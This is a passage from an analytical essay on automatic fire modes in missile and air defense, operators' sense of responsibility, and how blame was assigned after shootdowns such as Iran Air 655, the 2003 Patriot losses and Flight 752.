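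Faster computing could also give people more time. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a September request for software that turns sensor data into a picture of the threat within five seconds, and preferably two. The Pentagon wants the software's alerts to support human analysts, human supervisors or fully automated systems. If an officer has 24 seconds to decide after a five-second delay, cutting the delay to two seconds gives the officer 27. Or the military could use those three seconds to fire sooner.

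The Pentagon has not announced which of these it will choose. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests, one of them in June, examined the control software and the links between sensors and weapons. Officials had not disclosed the overall design by August, and further tests depended on funding for 2027. In late October, Gopalaswamy and Dant wrote that the contracts awarded so far covered interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rules connecting a detection to a shot.

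### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each cause should leave a different pattern in how militaries buy and use their systems.

| Main cause | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Automatic fire even at a single missile, but only when the window is shorter than a human decision | Fits the fastest sea-skimmers and boost-phase defense; does not fit Patriot in 1984 |
| Numbers | Approval for single tracks, automatic fire during raids | Fits the threat Aegis was built for and Guetlein's plan |
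| Reuse of older software | An automatic mode that exists before the threat later used to justify it | Fits Patriot |
| Staffing and cost | Automatic fire at slow threats that a person could judge | Fits Michael's laser example |
| Trust | Wider use after a success, without a change in the threat | Fits Patriot after 1991 |

Militaries could test these patterns with records they may already have. For each engagement, analysts would need the mode in use, the number of tracks and an estimate of the decision window. They could then compare attacks that were the same size but had different windows, and attacks that had the same window but different sizes. Bode and Watts could not do this for the 28 systems they studied because the orders governing how crews use them are mostly secret.

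A change in equipment would be a better test. When a radar aircraft joins a group of ships, the window against a 900 m/s missile can grow from 20 seconds to several minutes. If captains then return to semi-automatic mode, time pressure was probably their reason for leaving it. If they stay in automatic mode even against single missiles, neither time pressure nor the number of missiles can explain the choice, and habit or trust is a more likely explanation.

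Golden Dome may offer another test of whether time pressure explains automation. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's control system could later go to American forces overseas. Those forces would be defending bases in airspace they share with friendly and civilian aircraft, as Patriot crews did when they inherited logic from Safeguard. If the military keeps the software's automatic settings without first working out how much time the new crews have, it will repeat what Hawley describes.

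## Does a nominal veto weaken an operator's sense of responsibility?

A crew running a battery in automatic mode can still stop a shot but may come to feel that the machine is doing the shooting. Mary Cummings, who warned about automation bias in military command, attributes this feeling to a "moral buffer", the psychological distance that an interface puts between operators and the harm they do through it. Operators who feel less responsible have less reason to look for mistakes, so the feeling affects safety as well as ethics.

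### Cummings's argument

Cummings set out the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which deals with weapons that need human input only when their goal changes. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) applied it to other software that advises people, including hospital systems.

Part of the buffer is physical distance. Cummings cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reported that soldiers often refuse to kill hand to hand but almost never refuse to fire from far away. She also cites Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when they could not.

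A screen makes the target more abstract, because the operator sees a symbol instead of an aircraft with people in it. Cummings worries about interfaces that resemble video games. Her example is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cute cartoon dog, which she thought could detach planners from the deaths they were planning.

The buffer also grows when people treat the computer as a legitimate authority. Cummings describes APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors only to consult it. But its advice has been consistently accurate, and she fears that overworked staff could come to follow it by habit and feel that the computer had ended life support. She thinks people are more likely to see a machine as an independent agent if it acts on its own and gives little feedback, as when airline pilots ask "What is it doing?"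 about their flight computers.

An officer who approves every Patriot shot and one who can only veto shots see the same symbol from the same truck, so distance and abstraction affect both equally. The computer's authority is the only reason to expect a veto to weaken responsibility more than approval does, because in automatic mode the computer acts before the officer does.

Cummings also discusses Patriot's two shootdowns of allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, which she misdates to 2004. She writes that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that poorly trained operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution under management by exception. She suggests that deeper problems of responsibility contributed to these failures. But the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves and had about a minute to decide, and the director in the F/A-18 case did not realize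 that his order would fire anything. Bad training and missing information can explain both losses without a moral buffer.

Both of Cummings's papers argue from earlier psychology. She did not measure how responsible any missile crew felt.

### One option or several

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. They analyzed results from 274 people recruited online, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, an alarm sounded, and ten seconds later the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose.

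Participants with one available action felt significantly less responsible for a crash than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood it less. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. This result differs slightly from that of an earlier experiment described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, in which people's sense of control kept rising with the number of alternatives.

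A usable veto gives an operator two options, letting the system fire or stopping it, so on this evidence it could preserve his sense of responsibility. An unusable veto is more like the single-action condition. Participants in that condition could reject the AI's choice, but rejecting it would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

The result may have another explanation. The AI always left the correct action available until the last flight, so participants with one option could hardly go wrong before then. The others had more chances to crash the drone through their own bad choices, which may have made them feel more responsible.

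No participant could have prevented the last crash, but those with several options did not know that. Their sense of responsibility may therefore have depended more on seeming to have a choice than on any real control over the outcome. If so, a convincing veto button could make an operator feel responsible for a shot he had no time to stop. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

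### Advice from a machine

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues used a task that looks more like air defense. They showed 31 Belgian military cadets a grid that represented a radar display, with gray squares for groups of allied soldiers and sometimes a white square for an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allied soldiers would die, but attacking could kill allies nearby. For example, if 20 soldiers each faced a 30% risk of death, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire was slightly better.

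The cadets did the task with basic help in measuring distances, with an added scale showing the risk to allies, and with a yes-or-no recommendation. They then rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 (none) to 100 (full). The average was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, although the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The drop from 84 to 59 is large, but even the lowest average is well above the scale's midpoint of 0.

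The cadets also chose the option with the lower expected loss more often when given a recommendation than when given the risk scale. Feeling less responsible did not make their decisions worse by that measure, though the recommendations were based on the same expected-loss calculation.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets did a similar task with either an aggressive or a cautious AI. They felt less responsible with both, so the effect does not require an aggressive AI.

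People may give the answer they think a good officer should give, so researchers also use indirect measures of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. People usually judge the time between an action and its effect to be shorter when the action was voluntary. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight-simulator experiment with four levels of automation, in which participants steered an aircraft away from a conflict. Their estimates of this interval grew as the automation increased, which suggests that their sense of agency weakened.

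In the radar experiment, however, the cadets' estimates did not change significantly with the level of help. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* distinguishes agency, which concerns who performed an action, from responsibility, which concerns its outcome. This may explain the result, because a cadet can feel that he pressed the button himself and still feel that the computer shares responsibility for the deaths.

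Automation can also strengthen the sense of agency. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, asked participants to follow a moving target with a joystick. Participants' sense of agency rose with the level of automation and began to fall only when that level exceeded 90%. A gunner might feel more in control when a computer steadies his aim. But an operator who only watches for mistakes does almost none of the routine work, so he is probably past the point where more automation strengthens his sense of agency.

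### Responsibility along the chain of command

Missile crews also act under orders, which can weaken the sense of agency even without automation. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who gave painful shocks, and a victim. Agents felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also felt less agency when they gave orders than when they acted themselves, so the sense of agency did not simply pass from the agent to the commander.

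The same could happen in automatic mode. The officer who enters the engagement doctrine may expect the crew to catch mistakes, while the crew assumes the officer has already made the decision.

Military experience may change how orders affect the sense of agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) compared civilians, cadets and privates when they freely chose to give shocks and when they were ordered to. Only the civilians and senior cadets showed a weaker sense of agency under orders. The results for the other groups are hard to interpret, since they may have kept their sense of agency under orders or had little of it even when they chose freely. Individuals also differ, and *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* examines people who keep their sense of agency and responsibility under coercion.

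### What a deadline adds

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers, playing drone operators, either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The participants made these decisions with and without AI advice and rated their responsibility on the same scale of −100 to 100.

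| Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |
| Without AI advice | 75.2 |
| With AI advice | 69.1 |

The shorter deadline lowered the average responsibility rating by about 2.4 points on a 200-point scale, and AI advice lowered it by about 6. In the morally difficult scenarios, the deadline's effect was slightly larger, at 3.5 points. Time pressure alone therefore seems to do little to make people feel less responsible for their decisions.

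But if a participant missed the deadline, the experiment moved on to the next scenario. None of these experiments treated a participant's silence as permission to launch a weapon, so they did not test the main difference between approval and a veto.

An operator who had only five seconds may also be right to feel less responsible and to say afterward that the shot was not really his decision. Faas and colleagues note that moral responsibility usually requires a person to have contributed to the outcome and to have understood the situation well enough. Five seconds is too short to check a track for misclassification, so the operator may not have had that understanding.

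The battle watch captain during the USS Gettysburg incident, by contrast, had almost five minutes to order the ships to hold fire. If he had felt that the decision belonged entirely to the cruiser or its computers, that would have been closer to the detachment Cummings describes.

Researchers could distinguish detachment from an accurate sense of powerlessness by giving crews the same display but different decision windows, such as 5, 20 and 60 seconds. If crews felt more responsible when they had more time, they would be judging their own power fairly well. If they felt little responsibility even with 60 seconds to veto an engagement of a mislabeled track, the interface or their training would be a more likely cause.

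### Guilt and moral injury

Operators may also feel too much responsibility. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) argues that they can become morally "enmeshed" with an autonomous weapon and feel responsible for what it does. Alexander, a US Navy officer, compares them to an infantry commander who cannot control every Marine's actions but still feels morally responsible if one breaks the laws of war.

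Alexander thinks this could lead to moral injury, the psychological harm (such as guilt, shame and loss of trust) that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. An operator who doesn't veto a mistaken shot has failed to prevent it, even if the computer launched the missile. But his argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges there is little research on people who operate such weapons. Others expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because humans would no longer do the killing.

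Studies of drone operators provide more direct evidence of distress from killing at a distance. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on post-traumatic stress, links their moral injury partly to watching targets' daily routines and families before a strike and reviewing detailed footage of the deaths afterward. Missile crews do neither. They usually watch a symbol for seconds or minutes, and most of the targets they are meant to shoot down have nobody on board. After a mistaken shootdown, however, they may learn who died, and the dead may be from their own side.

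These findings are compatible with the experiments on felt responsibility. The Belgian cadets rated simulated decisions soon after making them, whereas moral injury follows real events and can develop later. An operator may feel that the computer is in charge when the missile launches, then feel intense guilt when he learns that it hit an airliner, even if he had no real chance to stop the shot.

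Moral injury can also come from betrayal. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, whom Alexander quotes, defines moral injury as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. An operator might feel betrayed by commanders who gave him a veto but not the time or information to use it.

The two bodies of evidence would conflict only if detachment during an engagement reliably protected operators from later distress. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to ask crews how responsible they felt soon after an engagement and follow their mental health for months or years.

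### Remedies that fit into seconds

Making people explain their decisions can improve their checking. Cummings cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that used a flight simulation. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer problems, followed fewer mistaken computer prompts and performed better overall.

Saying a ten-word reason aloud takes about 4 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. A crew with 77 seconds to judge a subsonic missile has time for that, but a crew with 10 seconds doesn't. Commanders could instead tell crews beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions after the engagement. Commanders should review decisions to hold fire as well as decisions to shoot, or crews may start favoring whichever choice brings fewer questions.

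A clearer display can save time. Cummings points out that the USS Vincennes's display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. A Patriot display could show which criteria a track had met and which evidence was missing, such as a transponder check that the battery could not perform. The operator would still need a few seconds to read this, so it would help little in the shortest windows.

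Cummings suggests designing systems that need as few decision-makers as possible, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. In missile defense, this could remove people who could catch a mistake, such as those around USS Gettysburg who had evidence that its targets were friendly. A better arrangement would make one officer responsible for each engagement and let everyone else object.

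Putting that officer's name on the screen would take no time, but it would be unfair if he could not stop the shot. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that they do not become scapegoats. When an engagement is too short for a real veto, the screen should name the officer who authorized automatic fire. *Meaningful human command* (2023) similarly proposes that people take responsibility before deployment, when they have time to deliberate. It suggests changing the pace of events in simulations to help them understand what they are authorizing.

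Commanders can also ask operators about their sense of responsibility after training exercises. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) provides questions for this, including one about exactly when they stopped feeling responsible. Trainers could compare the answer with the system's log. If an operator names the last moment at which he could have aborted the missile, he has correctly judged when his power to intervene ended. But if he names the moment the crew turned on automatic mode, when he still had a minute to stop each shot, he had stopped treating the veto as his to use.

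## Who is blamed when the operator does not stop a mistaken engagement?

Other people decide whether to blame an operator for a mistaken shot, however responsible he feels. The anthropologist Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident with an automated system, people often blame the nearest operator, even if he had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

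### Three accidents and an exception

In 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water drained out. Workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, but nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and an indirect one indicated too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The press at first blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

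In Elish's second case, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, and the flight computer returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

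Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognize her as a person, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges.

In each case, designers and managers had moved much of the control into the machine, while formal responsibility stayed with the operator. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft that the autopilot flies most of the way. Certification strengthens this effect, because regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

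In missile defense, a veto can shift blame to the operator. If the display showed the track and the abort command worked, an inquiry can conclude that the equipment performed properly and the operator was at fault, even if he had only five seconds to act.

Elish's exception is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press covered the story, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish concludes that a crumple zone is most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. Her comparison also suggests that operators are more exposed to blame when they had some sign of trouble and the machine worked as designed.

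She chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. She also studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability.

### When nobody deserves the blame

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose a mistaken shot kills someone. The operator had five seconds to stop it, his commander relied on honest test results, and the engineers could not have foreseen the combination of faults that caused it. Each of them contributed to the death, but none did anything clearly wrong.

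Elish connects the two ideas through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: many people contribute to them, everyone expects bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. The idea of a crumple zone describes how people may respond to such gaps in accountability, which is to blame the operator, but it does not explain why the gaps arise.

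The remedy depends on whether there is a true responsibility gap. If there is, punishing someone else would be as unfair as punishing the operator, and the military has to assign responsibility before the next engagement. There was no such gap at Three Mile Island, because the managers had made choices they could answer for, so the remedy was to look further up the organization.

### The two Patriot losses

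Of the air defense cases, the 2003 F/A-18 loss best fits Elish's idea. The Army board wanted a general to reprimand the tactical director for not stopping a missile he had never meant to fire. Hawley objected that the crews in both Patriot losses had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

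He also accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. In an invented example, one ballistic missile track in ten is false, and a certain warning sign accompanies 90% of false tracks and 20% of real ones. Out of 100 tracks, the sign appears on 9 false ones and 18 real ones. A director who sees the sign should still think the track is twice as likely to be real as false, but an investigator who knows it was false sees only a warning that the director ignored.

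The director also had less reason to worry than the board did. He could expect that firing at a false track would only waste an interceptor, whereas the board knew that the interceptor had hit a Navy jet.

The board may have been right despite hindsight bias, since the evidence for stopping the missile may have been strong. The Army could check by showing other trained directors recordings of several engagements, some real and some false, at their original speed and without the outcomes. If most of them let this interceptor fly, the reprimand would punish ordinary performance, but if most stopped it, the board would have a good case.

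The crew that shot down the Tornado fared better. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. Officials attributed the misidentification to the jet's faulty transponder.

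Central Command's explanation protected Patriot's reputation, as Elish would predict, but it blamed the victims' aircraft instead of the crew. Central Command cleared the crew because they had followed procedures, and did not say who was responsible for those procedures, including the criteria and training that the British board had criticized.

### USS Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, early leaks from the Navy's investigation seemed to fit the crumple zone well. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that investigators had blamed its operators. The blame was partly deserved because the crew had misread correct data, but the display's designers were also partly responsible for that mistake.

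The Pentagon then declined to punish anyone. Investigators had faulted Lieutenant Commander Lustig, who coordinated the ship's air defenses, for not properly verifying information he gave the captain. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the letter of censure against him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, instead called it "unconscionable" for Iran to let an airliner fly into a battle, the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

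Captain Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a high military award, when he left the ship the following year (the Los Angeles Times covered the ceremony in *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper*). According to a news article reposted by The Lockerbie Case (2015), he later commanded a unit that taught tactics to senior officers, and Lustig became second-in-command of another cruiser.

Other officers thought Rogers deserved more blame. Carlson, captain of USS Sides, wrote that the Vincennes had been "consistently aggressive" for a month and had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes an earlier encounter in which Rogers ordered the Sides to fall in behind an Iranian warship. Carlson's predecessor, Captain Hattan, protested over the radio that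 this would inflame the situation.

Carlson had his own decisions to defend, and an aggressive captain can still make an honest mistake about an aircraft. But Carlson was criticizing choices that Rogers had hours or weeks to make. An inquiry limited to whether Rogers acted reasonably in the last four minutes will miss those choices.

The Navy had been harder on the officers of USS Stark, who had held fire. It reprimanded the captain and his tactical action officer, and both left the service. A captain comparing the two cases could conclude that shooting was safer for his career. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and the Navy may have reacted more strongly to Stark because its own sailors died.

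### The Flight 752 trials

A Tehran military court convicted ten members of the armed forces in April 2023. It sentenced the commander of the Tor vehicle to 13 years in prison, 10 of them enforceable, and the others to between one and three years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran Court Issues Sentences Downing Ukraine Flight PS752* (2023). Aviacionline's *Iranian tribunal releases final ruling on Ukraine Boeing 737-800 missile strike case* reports that the others included members of the vehicle's crew and staff from the regional operations control center. *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing* quotes the judiciary, which blamed the commander's "ignorance of the situation" and his mistaken belief that the target was hostile.

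The Tor commander had more control than Elish's concept assumes. By Iran's account he broke an order to hold fire, and doing nothing would have saved the airliner. But his sentence was at least four times as long as anyone else's, even though people far above him had decided to leave the airspace open during a missile alert. Iran International's *Never forget, never forgive* (2025) reports that investigators summoned Hajizadeh, the head of the Guards' aerospace force, as a suspect and then cleared him.

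The victims' families called the proceedings a "show trial" that spared the main perpetrators (*Families Of Flight PS752 Victims Criticize Iran's Judiciary For 'Show Trial'*). The hearings were closed, and Human Rights Watch says the authorities never disclosed critical evidence for the claim of human error. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the court divided the blame fairly. Iran's Supreme Court later found 12 flaws in the ruling and sent it back to the military court. In January 2025 a lawyer for several families said six months had passed without a new trial.

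| Case | Outcome for those who fired or let the shot continue | Others whose choices mattered | Match with a moral crumple zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18, 2003 | Board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Designers, trainers, commanders who chose the standby arrangement | Strong |
| Tornado, 2003 | Cleared | Authors of the criteria, training and flight procedures | Weak: the system kept its reputation, but the crew escaped blame |
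| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Blamed for errors, not punished | Display designers; the captain, for his earlier choices | Partial |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 13 years in prison for the Tor commander | Senior commanders who left the airspace open | Partial: he could have held fire |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Investigators mostly blamed the captain | The admiral's staff; those responsible for training and faulty equipment | Partial: he had authority but poor information |

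In these cases, following procedure protected people from blame better than having little control did. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado for acting within the rules, and the Iranian court punished a man who had broken the rules. The F/A-18 director is the exception, since he seems to have misunderstood the system rather than disobeyed anyone. If blame depends on obedience, a crew can follow a bad engagement doctrine without being blamed, and the officers who wrote it may never have to defend it.

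### How observers divide blame

Elish relied on news coverage and official reports, which cannot separate the effect of automation from everything else about an accident. A 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues comes closer to isolating that effect. They asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

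When an operator fails to veto a mistaken engagement, the computer has usually mislabeled the track and the operator has not caught the error, so both are at fault. The result therefore suggests that the public would blame the computer too little. But the study's participants judged hypothetical car crashes, and military boards have more evidence and different loyalties.

A better experiment for missile defense would describe the same mistaken shot, give the operator either ten seconds or two minutes to stop it, and ask participants to divide 100 points of blame among the operator, the commander, the designers and the machine. If the operator's share were barely lower with ten seconds than with two minutes, people would be ignoring how little control he had. If the shorter time shifted blame from him to the commander, the public would be fairer to operators than Elish fears.

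### Is the gap a choice?

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the complexity of the machine itself. Commanders decide to field a system, set its limits and rely on its output, so they remain responsible even when they delegate the firing. He argues that they should not use a system in a setting where they cannot predict its behavior.

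He compares this with the US Navy's rule that a captain answers for a collision even if she was asleep when it happened. The Navy relieves her because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. In automatic mode, the same rule would make the officer who activated the doctrine answer for its results, including those nobody had time to veto.

Filler agrees with Elish that blame tends to shift down the hierarchy. He describes senior leaders who claim they lacked knowledge or control while their subordinates take the consequences. Elish thinks the structure of an automated system can cause this by accident, whereas Filler thinks leaders allow it.

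The Patriot losses support him to some extent. The same weapon shot down two friendly jets within weeks of each other, but one inquiry cleared the crew while the other recommended a reprimand. The technology alone cannot account for that difference, although the facts of the two engagements also differed.

An accident that no particular person could have foreseen is a harder problem for his view. Radar interference, launchers on standby, a misunderstood order and a jet in the wrong place combined to cause the F/A-18 loss. Hawley calls such events "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow for failures that become inevitable when a system's parts can interact in unexpected ways.

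But a commander may be able to foresee the risk without foreseeing the details. Suppose each battery in automatic mode has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a mistaken launch. Over 30 days, a single crew has about a 3% chance of one. For a commander with 40 batteries, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^(40 × 30) ≈ 70%

The crew can reasonably call the mistaken launch bad luck, but the commander accepted a risk that was more likely than not to produce one, and should be able to explain why the protection was worth it. Hawley's warnings and the Army's tests gave commanders some notice of this risk before 2003, though not a numerical estimate like this one.

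Filler also thinks computers can make accountability easier, because they record what information was available and which options were rejected. Investigators of the Vincennes benefited from such records. But a log of what was on the screen doesn't show what the operator had time to notice, so it can also make hindsight bias worse.

His argument is more convincing about who should be held responsible than about who will be. Institutions often investigate their own bad choices, and neither Rogers's medal nor Hajizadeh's clearance suggests that they readily hold senior people responsible.

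### What the law asks

An honest mistake about a target is usually not a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. An operator who mistakes an airliner for a missile does not intend to attack civilians.

This also limits the law of command responsibility. Under the same treaty, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. If the operator committed no crime, the commander usually cannot be held liable for one. The United States and Iran have not joined the treaty, but their military laws can punish lesser faults such as negligence or disobedience. The Navy's rule about the sleeping captain is broader still, because she can lose her command even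 if no one committed a crime.

The law of armed conflict separately requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and defensive fire counts as an attack. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. An operator with ten seconds may be able to do little more than read the label and listen for an objection. The officer who chose automatic mode the day before could have asked for flight schedules, tested the communications and narrowed the criteria. The duty therefore requires much more of him, though a court would judge him on what he could have known when he made that choice.

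A state can also be responsible when no individual is guilty of a crime. In its application in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran repeats that its forces shot down Flight 752 through human error and without the required authorization. It has not accepted that it broke the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty that forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Arguing that the crew disobeyed orders does little to help Iran's defense, since states are generally responsible for what their soldiers do on duty, even against orders.

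The council of the UN's civil aviation agency rejected Iran's preliminary objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions, and Iran appealed to the court. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed their response in March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The appeal concerns whether the council may hear the case, so it will not decide who was responsible for the deaths.

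Some liability has fallen outside the military. In 2024 an Ontario court found Ukraine International Airlines negligent for not properly assessing the risks before the flight left Tehran, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Canadian court upholds ruling ordering Ukraine International Airlines to compensate victims*. The ruling removed the airline's right to limit what it pays the families.

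## What standards has the veto been held to, and does it meet them?

The law of armed conflict requires feasible precautions but sets no minimum time for a human decision. Campaigners, academics and the Pentagon have each tried to define how much control a person should have over an automated weapon. Their standards are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

The earlier sea-skimmer, detected at 27.6 km and flying at 900 m/s, leaves an operator about 20 seconds to approve a shot in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the ship fires after its 6 seconds of machine time, when the missile is about 22 km away. An interceptor averaging 900 m/s meets it 12 seconds later, about 11 km from the ship. If the track appears on the screen 3 seconds before launch, the operator has only those 3 seconds to veto a self-guiding interceptor. If he can abort the interceptor in flight, he has at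 most 15 seconds, which is still less than the 22 seconds in the earlier example of a full check.

### Control as deliberation

The organization Article 36 started from the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. Roff and Moyes, who developed the idea of meaningful control for the organization, list four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

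An operator with 3 seconds can read the label on a track and do little else, so he lacks the clarity that Article 36 asks for. With 15 seconds he might have it, if he was already looking at the right part of the screen. But Roff and Moyes also count control that people exercise before an attack, and the officer who entered the ship's doctrine that morning may have understood it well. Whether the veto meets the standard therefore depends on whether the officer's earlier decision can substitute for the operator's.

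Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman would allow less to be decided in advance. They want a person to deliberate about each target, including what it is and whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate. For a single missile over open water, the operator mainly has to decide whether it is a missile at all, and 15 seconds might be enough. If four missiles arrive together, he has less than 4 seconds for each and cannot meet the standard.

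Applied strictly, this standard would probably also rule out the 20-second approval in semi-automatic mode. A navy that adopted it would have to lengthen the window or accept more hits.

### Control as the power to override

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, treated air defense as unproblematic because it targets munitions and because humans can override it.

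The first reason is about what commanders intend to hit, but in all five incidents that Bode and Watts study, the interceptor hit an aircraft with people on board. The reason is stronger for this sea-skimmer than for most targets, because hardly any crewed aircraft can fly at 900 m/s a few meters above the water. A mistake would more likely involve a false track, and the ship would usually lose only an interceptor, though the 2003 F/A-18 loss shows that firing at a false track can also destroy an aircraft.

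The second reason does not specify how much time the operator must have for an override. The ship therefore passes whether the operator has 15 seconds or 3, although 3 seconds is barely long enough to notice the track.

The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini also accept supervision with an override, but only for certain defensive uses, and they want a human to have a larger role in most other attacks. They want a human involved to catch malfunctions, to make sure someone can answer for the result, and to keep decisions about life and death with a moral agent. The need for a moral agent matters least when the target is an unmanned missile, which is a good reason to treat missile defense differently. But catching malfunctions matters as much as ever, and an operator with 3 seconds is a poor safeguard against them. Their exception is easiest to defend where the crew can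 abort in flight.

### Have operators already lost control?

Bode and Watts conclude that human control in specific targeting decisions has become essentially meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. They also have less left to control as militaries hand more tasks to the machine. Bode and Watts describe the resulting role as "minimal but impossibly complex", since the operator mostly watches but is supposed to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

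One proposed standard would have international law require that operators understand the system, understand the situation and can scrutinize the machine's choice of target. Operators can learn the system in training before deployment, but understanding the situation and scrutinizing the target take time during the engagement. In the sea-skimmer case, an operator with 3 seconds fails this standard and one with 15 might meet it.

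Their evidence is a catalog of 28 air defense systems and a closer study of five shootdowns involving four of them. The aircraft shot down were Iran Air 655, Flight 752, the Tornado, the F/A-18 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board.

All five cases are failures, so they can show how human control breaks down but not how often. Militaries publish too few records of stopped engagements for anyone to calculate a failure rate.

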